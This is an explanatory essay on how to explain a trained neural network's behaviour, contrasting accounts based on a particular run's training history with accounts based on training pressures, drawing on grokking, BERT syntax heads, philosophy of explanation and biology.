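# Explaining a trained neural network by its training history and by what it could have learned instead

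## What it means to ask why a trained network behaves as it does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for each input. Engineers choose an architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect), a collection of examples, and a procedure that uses the examples to set the weights, rather than choosing each weight themselves. The finished network may translate, play chess or write software, and its makers may have little idea how it does so.

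When a trained network does something surprising, people explain it in different ways. Some look inside the network for the parts that produced the output. Some test it on many inputs and describe the pattern they find. Others look at its training, including what the training rewarded, the order in which the network learned things, and which other ways of doing the task it could have learned but didn't. Answers based on training are common and easy to make up, and people disagree about whether they explain anything and what evidence would show that one is true.

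### How training works

Training starts from random weights. The network produces outputs for the examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. When the network assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Trott's *How a model got its weights* illustrates this with the words "I like my coffee with cream and". A good language model gives "sugar" a higher probability than a bad one does, so its loss is smaller. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser moves each weight slightly in that direction, and the process repeats with the updated weights. This method is called gradient descent. A training run is one complete execution of it, from initial weights to finished network.

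One number, the seed, determines all the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed gives a different run of the same procedure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that researchers save during training. The network's training history is the whole sequence of data, updates and intermediate states. Trott complains that researchers, himself included, mostly study the final checkpoint and so learn almost nothing about how training produced those weights.

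The training examples almost never determine which function a network learns, because countless functions agree on any finite sample and disagree elsewhere. A given architecture and optimiser tend to produce some of these functions and not others, a tendency called inductive bias. It overlaps with training pressure, which is anything in the objective, the data or the optimiser that makes some solutions more likely than others.

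### A network that adds

This is easier to follow in a network small enough to analyze in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest as a test.

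The network was a transformer, the architecture used in large language models, but it had only one layer. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives a little over 200,000 weights. The optimiser went through the training pairs 40,000 times. At every step it also applied weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if its size lowers the loss enough.

At least two different solutions fit the training pairs equally well. A network of that size can store 3,830 answers as a lookup table, which is useless for any other pair, or it can contain a general method. By the end of training, long after it had mastered the training pairs, the network got nearly all the held-back pairs right. It used a general method, turning each number into a rotation and adding the angles. Nanda and colleagues repeated the run with four other seeds and found the same method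 in all five networks.

### Three questions behind one "why"

The finished network from the main run outputs 37 when given 100 and 50. Assuming this pair was not in the training set, why does the network give that answer?

The question may be about that single output. The answer then traces how the finished network's weights and rotations turn these inputs into the highest score for 37. The question may instead be why this network contains rotations at all, when a lookup table would have fit the training pairs. Inspecting the finished weights reveals the rotations but doesn't explain how they got there. Or the question may be about networks in general, and why training runs of this sort tend to produce rotations whatever the seed. That is a regularity across many networks, and dissecting a single one gives a researcher no evidence that the regularity exists.

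Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*. They grant that it is useful to know why a model did X on input Y, especially to companies that must answer for their products, but they think a science should instead ask why the model developed the behaviour. That question is about a single model, whereas the advantage they claim for studying training is that an account of the process applies to any network the process produces. The reason one network acquired a mechanism can differ from the reason such networks usually acquire it.

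Each of these questions also leaves an alternative unstated, and different alternatives require different answers, all of them correct. The network gives 37 rather than 36 because the angles for 100 and 50 add up to one that matches 37 and misses 36. It gives 37 rather than 150 because it has only 113 possible outputs, 0 to 112. It gives 37 rather than some wrong number, which it would most likely have given after 5,000 passes through the data, because training went on for long enough.

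The explanation of a mechanism also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The rotations in the main run have five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns as the input goes from 0 to 113. In another run, which differed only in its seed, the frequencies are 17, 32, 42 and 51. The best explanation of why the main network has rotations rather than a lookup table is regularisation, the general name for devices such as weight decay that discourage a network from merely fitting its examples. Nanda and colleagues report that without any regularisation, the networks never got beyond their training pairs. Weight decay can't explain why the main network has its particular frequencies rather than those of the other run, because both runs had the same weight decay. The seed explains that difference, but it doesn't explain why the main network has no lookup table, since none of the five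 seeds led to one.

The contrast can be made more specific. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn one of two circular methods for modular addition, the "Clock" or the "Pizza". Explaining why a network has circles rather than a table does not explain why it has a Clock rather than a Pizza. Many disagreements about why a network does something disappear once both sides say which alternative they have in mind.

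### When an answer explains

Once the contrast is stated, we still need a way to test whether an answer is good. The most useful test comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who set it out at length in a 2003 book. It requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if something else had differed. The idea was already in Woodward (1997), where a good explanation "locates its explanandum" (the thing to be explained) "within a space of alternative possibilities" and shows how the conditions it cites determine which possibility occurs.

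According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention changes C and affects E, if at all, only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard case. Explaining why E had the value e requires a causal generalisation E = f(C), the fact that C had the value c, and a derivation of e from the two. The generalisation must also specify what E would have been for other values of C.

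The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long straight wire. At distance r from a wire with charge density λ, the field is λ/(2πε₀r), where ε₀ is a constant of nature. Halving the charge halves the field, and if the wire is bent into a loop, the underlying law gives the new field. Painting the wire another colour does not change the field, so the colour has no place in the explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another example, in which a man takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

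In the adding network, regularisation passes the test as an explanation of why the network solves pairs outside its training set, because removing it changes the result. The choice of 113 as the modulus fails as an explanation of why the network uses rotations, because Nanda and colleagues tried other prime numbers and the networks still learned variants of the same method. An explanation that passes may still hold only over a limited range. Hooke's law describes how a spring's force changes as it stretches, but only until the spring breaks. Similarly, what is true of regularisation when the training set is 30% of the pairs may not be true when it is nearly all of them.

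Most descriptions don't explain what they describe. A birdwatcher's guide may accurately describe how every species looks, but it explains nothing that biologists want to know, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* observes. A printed list of the network's 12,769 answers would likewise describe its behaviour without explaining it. The short rule "it adds modulo 113" explains more, since it implies that the inputs 101 and 50 would have given 38. This is a behavioural explanation, one that deals in regularities between inputs and outputs. It shows how the output would differ if the input were changed, but not if anything else were changed.

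The weights are a harder case. In principle, one could write out a whole language model as a single gigantic formula, but Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that this would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle questions about a model's causal mechanisms by remarking that it only predicts the next word or multiplies matrices. Yet one can use the formula to answer what-if questions, by changing a weight and recomputing the output. Woodward's test alone therefore admits something that few people would accept as an explanation. The test is good at excluding irrelevant factors but much less useful for ranking the relevant ones.

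It is also possible to predict a network's behaviour without being able to explain it. In all five addition runs, the network had memorised its training pairs by about the 1,400th pass, so anyone could predict, probably correctly, that a sixth seed would do the same, without knowing why. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about larger models. Laboratories forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget with reasonable accuracy, and one could forecast other properties by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives them. They regard the ability to predict as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. However, understanding does not require being able to predict everything of interest. Nanda and colleagues can explain much of why their networks come to solve the held-back pairs, but they admit they have no general way to predict when it will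 happen.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists faced a similar confusion over "why" questions. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. A cold air mass had passed over that day, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. These are proximate causes, which act on the individual animal at the time. But warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and over thousands of generations natural selection has given them a constitution that responds to such cues. These are ultimate causes. The answer also depends on what the bird's departure is being compared with. The weather explains why it left that night rather than a week earlier, while its inherited constitution explains why it left at all, when the screech owl nesting next to it stayed.

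Mayr held that the two sorts of cause answer different questions and are not alternatives. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, biologists still widely accept this view, with both good and bad consequences. On this view, discovering the effect of day length does not refute the explanation about starvation. By the same reasoning, finding the rotations in the adding network does not refute the claim that weight decay favoured them.

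Training resembles both individual development and natural selection, which Mayr kept apart, so it is hard to classify the finished mechanism as "proximate" and training as "ultimate". Training happens to one network over time, as growth happens to one organism, and Mayr in his later writings counted individual development as proximate. *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes him reserving "ultimate" largely for natural selection. But training also repeatedly applies a standard of success, the loss, and keeps what lowers it, which is more like selection, although an ordinary run has no population of networks and no generations.

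Salmon's distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal approaches, fits networks better. An etiological explanation traces the causal history of an event, and a constitutive explanation describes the internal mechanisms that account for the event's nature. Explanations that appeal to training are all etiological, but the example of biology shows that etiological explanation includes two different things.

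### Path and pressure

An explanation by the path of training describes what happened in a particular run, including where the weights began, which structure formed first, and what later steps built on it. An explanation by the pressures of training describes conditions that would have pushed most runs the same way. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, but where a marble released on a ridge ends up depends almost entirely on the point of release. The path dependence of a trained network is the degree to which it depends on early or random events in its run, and it can vary between features. In the adding network, path dependence seems low for the use of rotations and high for the choice of frequencies. Even for the frequencies, "because of the seed" is an incomplete explanation by path, because it gives the starting point but omits every step from there to 14, 35,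 41, 42 and 52.

The path a network took through training and the pressures that shaped it require different evidence. Checkpoints from one run can reveal its path, but they cannot show that another run would have taken the same one. Many runs under varied conditions can reveal a pressure without showing how any one of the networks developed. Biderman and colleagues note that studying a phenomenon across seeds means treating whatever is peculiar to a seed as noise. This is right for studying pressures, but it discards the evidence needed to trace one particular network's path.

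Biderman and colleagues use the example of data attribution, which tries to find the training examples most responsible for a given behaviour. One method estimates how much an example would matter on average if the data were reshuffled and the network retrained. Another estimates how much it affected the network in the actual training run. Data that comes late in training has more influence, so an example that came last may matter a great deal to the actual network but little on average over reshuffled runs. Both results can be right because they answer different questions. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two questions.

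Views on what best explains a trained network's behaviour fall roughly into four groups. Biderman and colleagues, like Trott, hold that a scientific account of the behaviour has to include how it developed. Others point to training pressure, saying that a network does what its objective, data and optimiser made likely, whatever the details of the run. A third group looks to the finished network, either to its internal mechanism or to regularities in its behaviour. Sceptics doubt that stories about training explain much, since anyone can tell one after the fact and hardly anyone can repeat a large model's training to check it.

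## The view that behaviour must be explained by how it developed

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, has made the boldest case that nobody can understand a finished network apart from its development. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside networks. In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra uses the title phrase for the habit of looking only at the finished network and ignoring how it developed.

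Saphra's first example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries Europeans believed that the host bird felt honoured by its holy guest and fed it out of devotion. They were right that the host fed the chick, but they didn't know the evolutionary history, in which the cuckoo is a parasite that tricks its host. She thinks interpretability researchers often make the same mistake when they observe something real in a network and then add a pleasing story about what it is for.

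Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, but in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a famous line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". (Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a random sample of the examples.) She also separates how a model works from why it works that way. A researcher may get more French from a model by increasing one neuron's activity, which shows part of how the model writes French. Saphra says that to predict what the model will do in future, we also need to know why it works that way.

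### What a single checkpoint can hide

Part of a finished network may be vestigial, meaning that it once had a use and lost it, like the human tailbone. Another part may be a spandrel, which is biologists' term for a by-product that never had a use. The human chin may be one. A network also needs some structures in order to learn but hardly uses them afterwards. Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, compares these stepping stones to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal has wings. A stepping stone from early in training can become vestigial by the end.

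The usual way to find out whether a part matters is to disable it in the finished network and see what goes wrong. This can make a part look more or less important than it is. Suppose a vestigial part still produces a signal that other parts have come to cancel. Disabling the vestige leaves those parts cancelling a signal that no longer exists, so performance suffers and the vestige looks important. Conversely, *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that a network may contain several copies of something important, and disabling any one of them may do little harm. The paper adds that the test removes a neuron from a network that was trained with that neuron present. It can't show whether the network had to learn such neurons in the first place.

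### Neurons that respond to one class

Leavitt and Morcos studied networks that sort images into classes, such as cats. Some neurons in these networks respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest, and researchers had often taken them as a sign of what the network was doing. A neuron's selectivity score is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average response to the class that activates it most and b is its average response to the other classes. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. Scores range from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

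Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead of disabling neurons afterwards. They added the average selectivity to the loss, with a multiplier that could discourage or encourage it, and trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. Discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in one type of network. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Neither type, then, needs most of the selectivity it acquires. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every type they tried. Saphra tells Quanta that performance improves when training prevents selective neurons from forming, which is true of the first type but not of the second.

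In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained larger image networks for 90 passes through the data and measured the neurons' class selectivity after each pass. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, fell over the next few, and settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last layers, which have to tell the classes apart. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in the earlier layers of a finished network are left over from early training.

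They then penalised selectivity in those layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the start made the networks clearly less accurate, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass or later. A researcher with only the finished network could not have discovered this. Disabling the most selective neurons in the earlier layers of that network does less damage than disabling neurons at random, so the researcher would reasonably conclude that the selective neurons had never mattered.

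The evidence that trained networks no longer need these neurons is stronger than the evidence that networks must have them early in training. A weak penalty on selectivity from the beginning made little difference. When the strong penalty lasted only for the first few passes, the networks recovered, but took more than 20 further passes to do so. Strongly encouraging selectivity in the early passes also did harm, so some of the damage may come from imposing any powerful second objective on a network that has barely begun to learn. Ranadive and colleagues don't know how early selectivity helps. They guess that the untrained network is nearly linear, so crude class detectors in its early layers can pass their results almost directly to the output. They also tested only one family of networks, trained on one collection of images.

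### Grammar in BERT

Saphra's main example comes from language. When a transformer processes a word, components called attention heads let it draw on other words, giving each a weight. In BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, some heads specialise in grammar. One may put most weight on the object of a verb, another on the adjective that modifies a noun. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study Saphra also worked on, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked whether such models need this syntactic attention to handle grammar.

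They measured the structure by taking the best head for each type of grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest link joined a word to its grammatical partner. They measured the ability with BLiMP, a test made up of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A typical pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

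First they compared 25 finished models trained with different seeds. The amount of syntactic attention did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability or with the loss. This is evidence against the idea that syntactic attention produces grammatical ability, since one might expect models with more of it to do better, but it doesn't rule the idea out. Saphra suggests that changing the seed may not vary syntactic attention enough to make a visible difference. A model may also need a certain amount and gain nothing from more.

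Next, Chen and colleagues retrained BERT with three seeds and examined the checkpoints. In each run, the structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and the loss fell steeply. Grammatical ability began to rise abruptly just as the structure levelled off. These sudden improvements remained when the researchers switched to continuous scores from all-or-nothing marking, which can sometimes make gradual improvement look sudden.

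One thing can regularly precede another without causing it, so Chen and colleagues intervened in the training. They used a program to mark the grammatical relations in the training text, and then changed the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

For each related pair, the added term takes the strongest attention that any head gives to the link. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps, where GLUE is a collection of general language tasks:

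| Syntactic attention during training | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar (BLiMP) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither the jump in structure nor the later jump in grammar occurred. Promoting it made both come earlier. This is much better evidence than the order of events alone, because the researchers changed the structure and the grammar changed with it. But guessing would get half the pairs right, so the suppressed models, which scored 0.67, still had a fair amount of grammar. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical capabilities, yet they also accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some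 of them. It would be safer to call syntactic attention necessary for the way these models ordinarily acquire grammar.

The brief suppression in the last row slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which uses words from across the whole passage and depends less on grammar. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped early, at about 6,000 steps, which they interpret as the network learning this other strategy. If they stopped the suppression well before that point, syntactic attention still appeared, and did so sooner and more strongly than usual. If they stopped it long afterwards, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

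### Whether suppression did harm by another route

The penalty discourages attention to a word's grammatical partners, but that attention is useful for more than grammar. The partners are often right next to the word and reveal a lot about it. A penalised model therefore loses an easy source of information, whether or not it would have used that information for grammar. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest words no longer got most of the attention in the suppressed models. Perhaps the poor grammar was just one symptom of a generally worse model.

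These results count against the simplest version of this worry, because they show that a generally worse model need not have worse grammar. The models with promoted syntactic attention had a much worse loss than the suppressed ones, and did worse on GLUE, but their grammar was as good as that of ordinary models. It is still possible that grammar depends on attention to nearby words in general, and that the penalty happened to reduce that attention.

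Chen and colleagues admit that their intervention may have affected some entangled factor. They reply that they targeted syntax as narrowly as they could, and that grammatical ability still appeared after the structure when they changed when the structure formed. They would accept that the cause is something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than exactly what they measured. One could separate the two by training models with an equally strong penalty on attention between words that are just as close together but grammatically unrelated.

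Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a similar intervention on models that read from left to right. During training, the match between a model's predictions and the time people take to read each word improves until roughly when specialised heads form. It then stops improving or gets worse, although one might expect it to keep improving as the model gets better at predicting text. Disabling the heads one at a time gave mixed results, while suppressing their formation during training reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the damage comes from what the model learns after the heads have formed. If so, the cause does not lie in the heads of the finished model. But the mixed results could also arise if several heads produce the effect together, since disabling one at a time would miss this.

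It's less clear what syntactic heads do in a model whose training history is lost. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is" and forced all four heads to attend to "bed". If these heads determine which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should now give "made" a higher probability than "blooming". On a scale where 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Doing the same to four random heads had a similar effect on one measure and a somewhat smaller effect on another.

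Timkey and Linzen offer two possible explanations. Other parts of the network may hold the same information, or the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. Timkey and Linzen can't test the second explanation because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public. One could test the first without those checkpoints, by disturbing more of the finished network and seeing when its grammar fails.

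### Saphra's grid of evidence

Saphra sorts evidence about a structure in two ways. It may be observational (the structure is there, and so is the ability), correlational (networks with more of one have more of the other) or causal (changing one changes the other). And it may come from finished networks or from networks in development. Syntactic attention fills most of the grid:

| | Finished network | Network in development |
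|---|---|---|
| Observational | BERT has syntactic heads and handles grammar | The heads appear abruptly, then grammar improves |
| Correlational | No significant correlation across 25 models | (no example given) |
| Causal | Removing syntactic heads hurts more than removing others | Suppressing the heads during training weakens grammar |

One could fill the empty cell by checking whether grammar also improves early in the runs where the heads happen to form early.

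Saphra took the grid from the study of another bird, the tawny-flanked prinia, an African species in which each mother's eggs have their own markings. Early ornithologists concluded that the markings were camouflage. A rival hypothesis was that they help the prinia tell her own eggs from those of the parasitic cuckoo finch. Several kinds of evidence now support the rival hypothesis. The parasites' favourite hosts have more individually distinctive eggs than other birds do. Egg patterns are more elaborate on continents where parasitic birds have been around for longer. And when a host species spreads to an island without parasites, which is roughly a natural retraining experiment, its egg markings fade over the generations.

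Trott has evidence that doesn't fit neatly into the grid. He and a colleague studied heads that attend from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In one small model, these heads began doing this at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. Disabling the heads at successive checkpoints did no harm before the ability appeared, and afterwards weakened it without abolishing it. This is causal evidence from a developing network, but it shows only what the network was using at each checkpoint. Finding out what it needed in order to learn requires changing the training, as Chen and colleagues did.

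Trott's position is also milder than Saphra's. He calls the developmental approach "by no means a panacea" and doubts that any procedure will settle what language models are doing. He thinks researchers should aim for findings that support one another, including findings about a model's causal history.

### Predict, intervene, design

Saphra also co-wrote the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, which describes what people could do if they understood training. First, they could predict a property of a network before its training run ends, and ideally before it starts. Second, they could intervene when a run was heading towards a bad result. Third, they could design a network by choosing its properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. Biderman and colleagues regard all three abilities as signs of understanding, but not as proof of it.

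Progress so far is patchy. Biderman and some of the same colleagues predicted that models would memorise more of the text they saw late in training. Their first experiments found that order made no difference, but later work with better methods supported the prediction. Nobody can yet tell, without training a large model, which passages it will memorise. Designing a model's behaviour through training is harder still. Suppose you want an image generator to draw women as bankers at the same rate as women are bankers in the United States. Using that proportion in the training pictures doesn't work, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

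By this standard, the study of syntactic attention does well on intervention, since a penalty during the first 3,000 steps of training changed how the network developed. It does less well on prediction, because Chen and colleagues found the jump at 20,000 steps by looking for it and could not have worked out its timing beforehand from their account.

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that aims to predict such stages mathematically. Its central claim, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that many properties that are hard to analyse at a single checkpoint make sense in terms of how they developed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes its method. Researchers replace the real optimiser with an idealised form of Bayesian learning, predict the stages using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, and then check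 the predictions on real networks. In the theory, development is governed by a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the solution simple. A network might keep a simple solution for a while, then move rather suddenly to a more complex one that fits better.

Here, one solution is simpler than another if its local learning coefficient, λ, is lower. Among the weight settings near a solution, the volume of those whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε shrinks. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the BERT experiment.) With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value within its range, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ = 1/2. The coefficient is lower when the data constrain the weights less.

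Researchers can track this coefficient through training without knowing what to look for, and in small transformers it marks stages of learning. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) acknowledges that the coefficient alone doesn't show which computation changed, so researchers still have to examine the network's internals.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) pursue a related goal, which they call learning mechanics. They note that researchers can record every weight and update during training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. They want mathematical laws for broad averages, and hope learning mechanics will relate to the study of mechanisms as physics relates to biology. Such laws might explain why networks in general learn in stages, but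 probably not why one particular network has an attention head for direct objects.

### How much history is necessary

Saphra's proposals are more modest than her slogans. She recommends only that researchers take whatever analysis they apply to the final checkpoint and apply it to a few earlier ones too. In The Gradient she says that causal claims require interventions, and that even claims based on watching a network train may need experiments to confirm them. She also says that some claims don't need history. Even ancient humans could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood. Likewise, a researcher can establish from a finished network alone that a neuron responds to a particular property, or that the network still holds particular information.

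She shows why with a gap in her own work. She and her colleagues had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that they fell into clusters, which handled unfamiliar text differently. The natural explanation was that each run had got stuck in its own region of possible weights. But they could not rule out from the finished networks alone that one cluster consisted of slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. The checkpoints showed that the most typical members of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some other models crossed over to the better cluster. The best case for looking at history is that, as here, a few extra measurements can exclude a rival explanation.

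A different objection is that nobody needs such explanations. Engineers have built capable systems by running large experiments, testing the results and fixing what goes wrong, with very little theory of why training produces what it does. Biderman and colleagues don't deny this success but argue that it is fragile, because without a theory engineers can't foresee failures, can't count on a fix to work elsewhere and learn little about larger models from smaller ones. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men as chief executives, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, without changing the bias in the model. Safety training after the main training can fail if a user merely puts a harmful question in the past tense.

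These examples show that repairs after training are often superficial, but not that a better understanding of training would have prevented the problems. The case of the bankers suggests that, at least for bias, that understanding doesn't exist yet. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary and want theory to supplement them. They compare AI with early aviation, where designers worked by trial and error and flight became predictable only once there was a theory of aerodynamics. This comparison supports the engineers' approach more than Biderman and colleagues intend, because the Wright brothers flew before that theory existed.

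## The view that what training rewards explains what the network does

Many explanations of neural networks name the task, and whatever else training rewarded, but leave out the order in which the network learned things. Similarly, an aircraft designer can often explain a wing's shape by saying that other shapes gave less lift, without knowing which prototypes came before it. People who favour such explanations think that Saphra asks for more than is usually necessary, because if nearly every training run would have reached the same result, the checkpoints from one run add little.

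### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

The philosopher Elliott Sober described the general pattern in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). An equilibrium explanation explains the state a system has reached by showing that many different starting points would have led to it.

The marble in the bowl is a simple case. We can explain why it is at the bottom without having seen its release, because every slope inside the bowl leads down to that point and friction uses up the marble's energy. If it rolled in from the left, it would have ended up there from the right as well, which is what "it would have happened anyway" means. Where the marble stops depends on the shape of the bowl, not on where within the rim it was released.

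Gradient descent can bring a single weight w to nearly the same value from different starting points. Suppose the loss is w². Its slope is 2w, so an optimiser with a step size of 0.1 subtracts 0.2w at each step and leaves 0.8w. After 20 steps, a weight that began at 5 is about 0.06, and one that began at −3 is about −0.03. To explain why the weight is near zero, we need the loss, the step size and the number of steps, but we hardly need the starting value.

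The classic case in biology is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species produce males and females in equal numbers. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out the steps. If males are more common at birth, a newborn female has better mating prospects than a newborn male and can expect more offspring. Parents with a genetic tendency to produce daughters therefore have more grandchildren than average, and the tendency spreads. As the ratio approaches 1:1, the advantage disappears. The same reasoning applies if females are more common, so 1:1 is the equilibrium. A biologist can give this explanation without knowing what the ratio was a million years ago.

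Some equilibria depend more on the starting point than others. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* discusses Sober's example of a population with two traits, A and B, in which selection favours whichever is rarer. The population moves towards the same stable proportion from any starting mixture, unless it is entirely A or entirely B, in which case it stays as it is. Networks can get stuck in a similar way. If a network's output is w₁ × w₂ × input, the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both start at zero, neither ever changes. Sober calls an equilibrium global if the system reaches it from any starting point, and local if the system has to start within some range. An explanation needs more detail about the starting point when the equilibrium is more local.

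Philosophers disagree about whether these explanations are causal. Sober thought one could explain a global equilibrium despite "considerable ignorance of the actual forces and initial conditions", and so without knowing the cause. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, makes a similar claim about many models that explain a trait as the best available compromise. Pendergraft replies that such explanations still give causal information, though not about the particular process that occurred. The disagreement matters little for explaining networks, because by Woodward's test the shape of the bowl is relevant and the release point isn't, whether or not we call the explanation causal.

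An equilibrium explanation has two parts. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been sitting in the office for hours. The room determines what temperature the coffee settles at, and the hours explain why it has already reached that temperature. People who explain networks by training pressure tend to forget the second part. Weight decay acted on the adding network from the first step, yet after 5,000 passes through the data the network still got most of the held-back pairs wrong.

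We also need to know what happens from other starting points, which for a network usually means training with several random seeds. All five seeds of the adding network led to rotations. But even if 45% of seeds led to something else, all five would still lead to rotations about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The five runs are decent evidence that rotations are the usual result, but they don't show that rotations were nearly inevitable.

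### Hard tasks and few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a reason to expect similar results from different starting points without trying them all. They discuss the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, which processes an image in a series of areas, from V1, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles, through V4 to IT. Olshausen and Field had trained a one-layer network to transmit images while keeping its overall activity low, and it developed edge detectors much like those in V1 without anyone building them in.

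Other researchers later trained deeper networks to name the objects in photographs. These networks predicted the activity of neurons in V1, V4 and IT at least as well as models fitted directly to neural recordings. Their training used no brain data, although researchers do have to fit a mapping from the network's units to the neurons. Untrained networks predicted this activity less well, as did shallower networks, layers of the trained network that corresponded to a different brain area, and even real neurons from other brain areas.

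Cao and Yamins conclude that recognising objects is so hard that few mechanisms can do it, and that evolution and engineers therefore arrived at similar ones. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the smaller its set of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which means A can't have more solutions than B. For example, far more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs into a thousand classes.

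Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, but it has a practical consequence. Scientists usually begin with a simplified version of a problem. This is a mistake if they want to find the solution that the brain uses, because the simplified version has many solutions that the brain doesn't use.

However, the tautology shows only that a harder task has no more solutions than an easier one, and the argument works only if the remaining solutions are alike. If an easy task has ten kinds of solution, a harder one might eliminate eight of them and leave the two that differ most. Only one function gets all 12,769 addition problems right, yet the Clock and the Pizza are different ways of computing it. Cao and Yamins describe their strategy as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular hard task leaves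 one kind of mechanism or several.

The difficulty of a training task is also easy to overestimate. The adding network only had to get about 3,830 pairs right. Each of the other 8,900 or so could have had any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training pairs is 113 to the power of about 8,900. By Cao and Yamins's definition, fitting those pairs is a far easier task than addition. Weight decay supplied the missing constraint, so anyone who argues from the difficulty of the task has to count weight decay as part of it.

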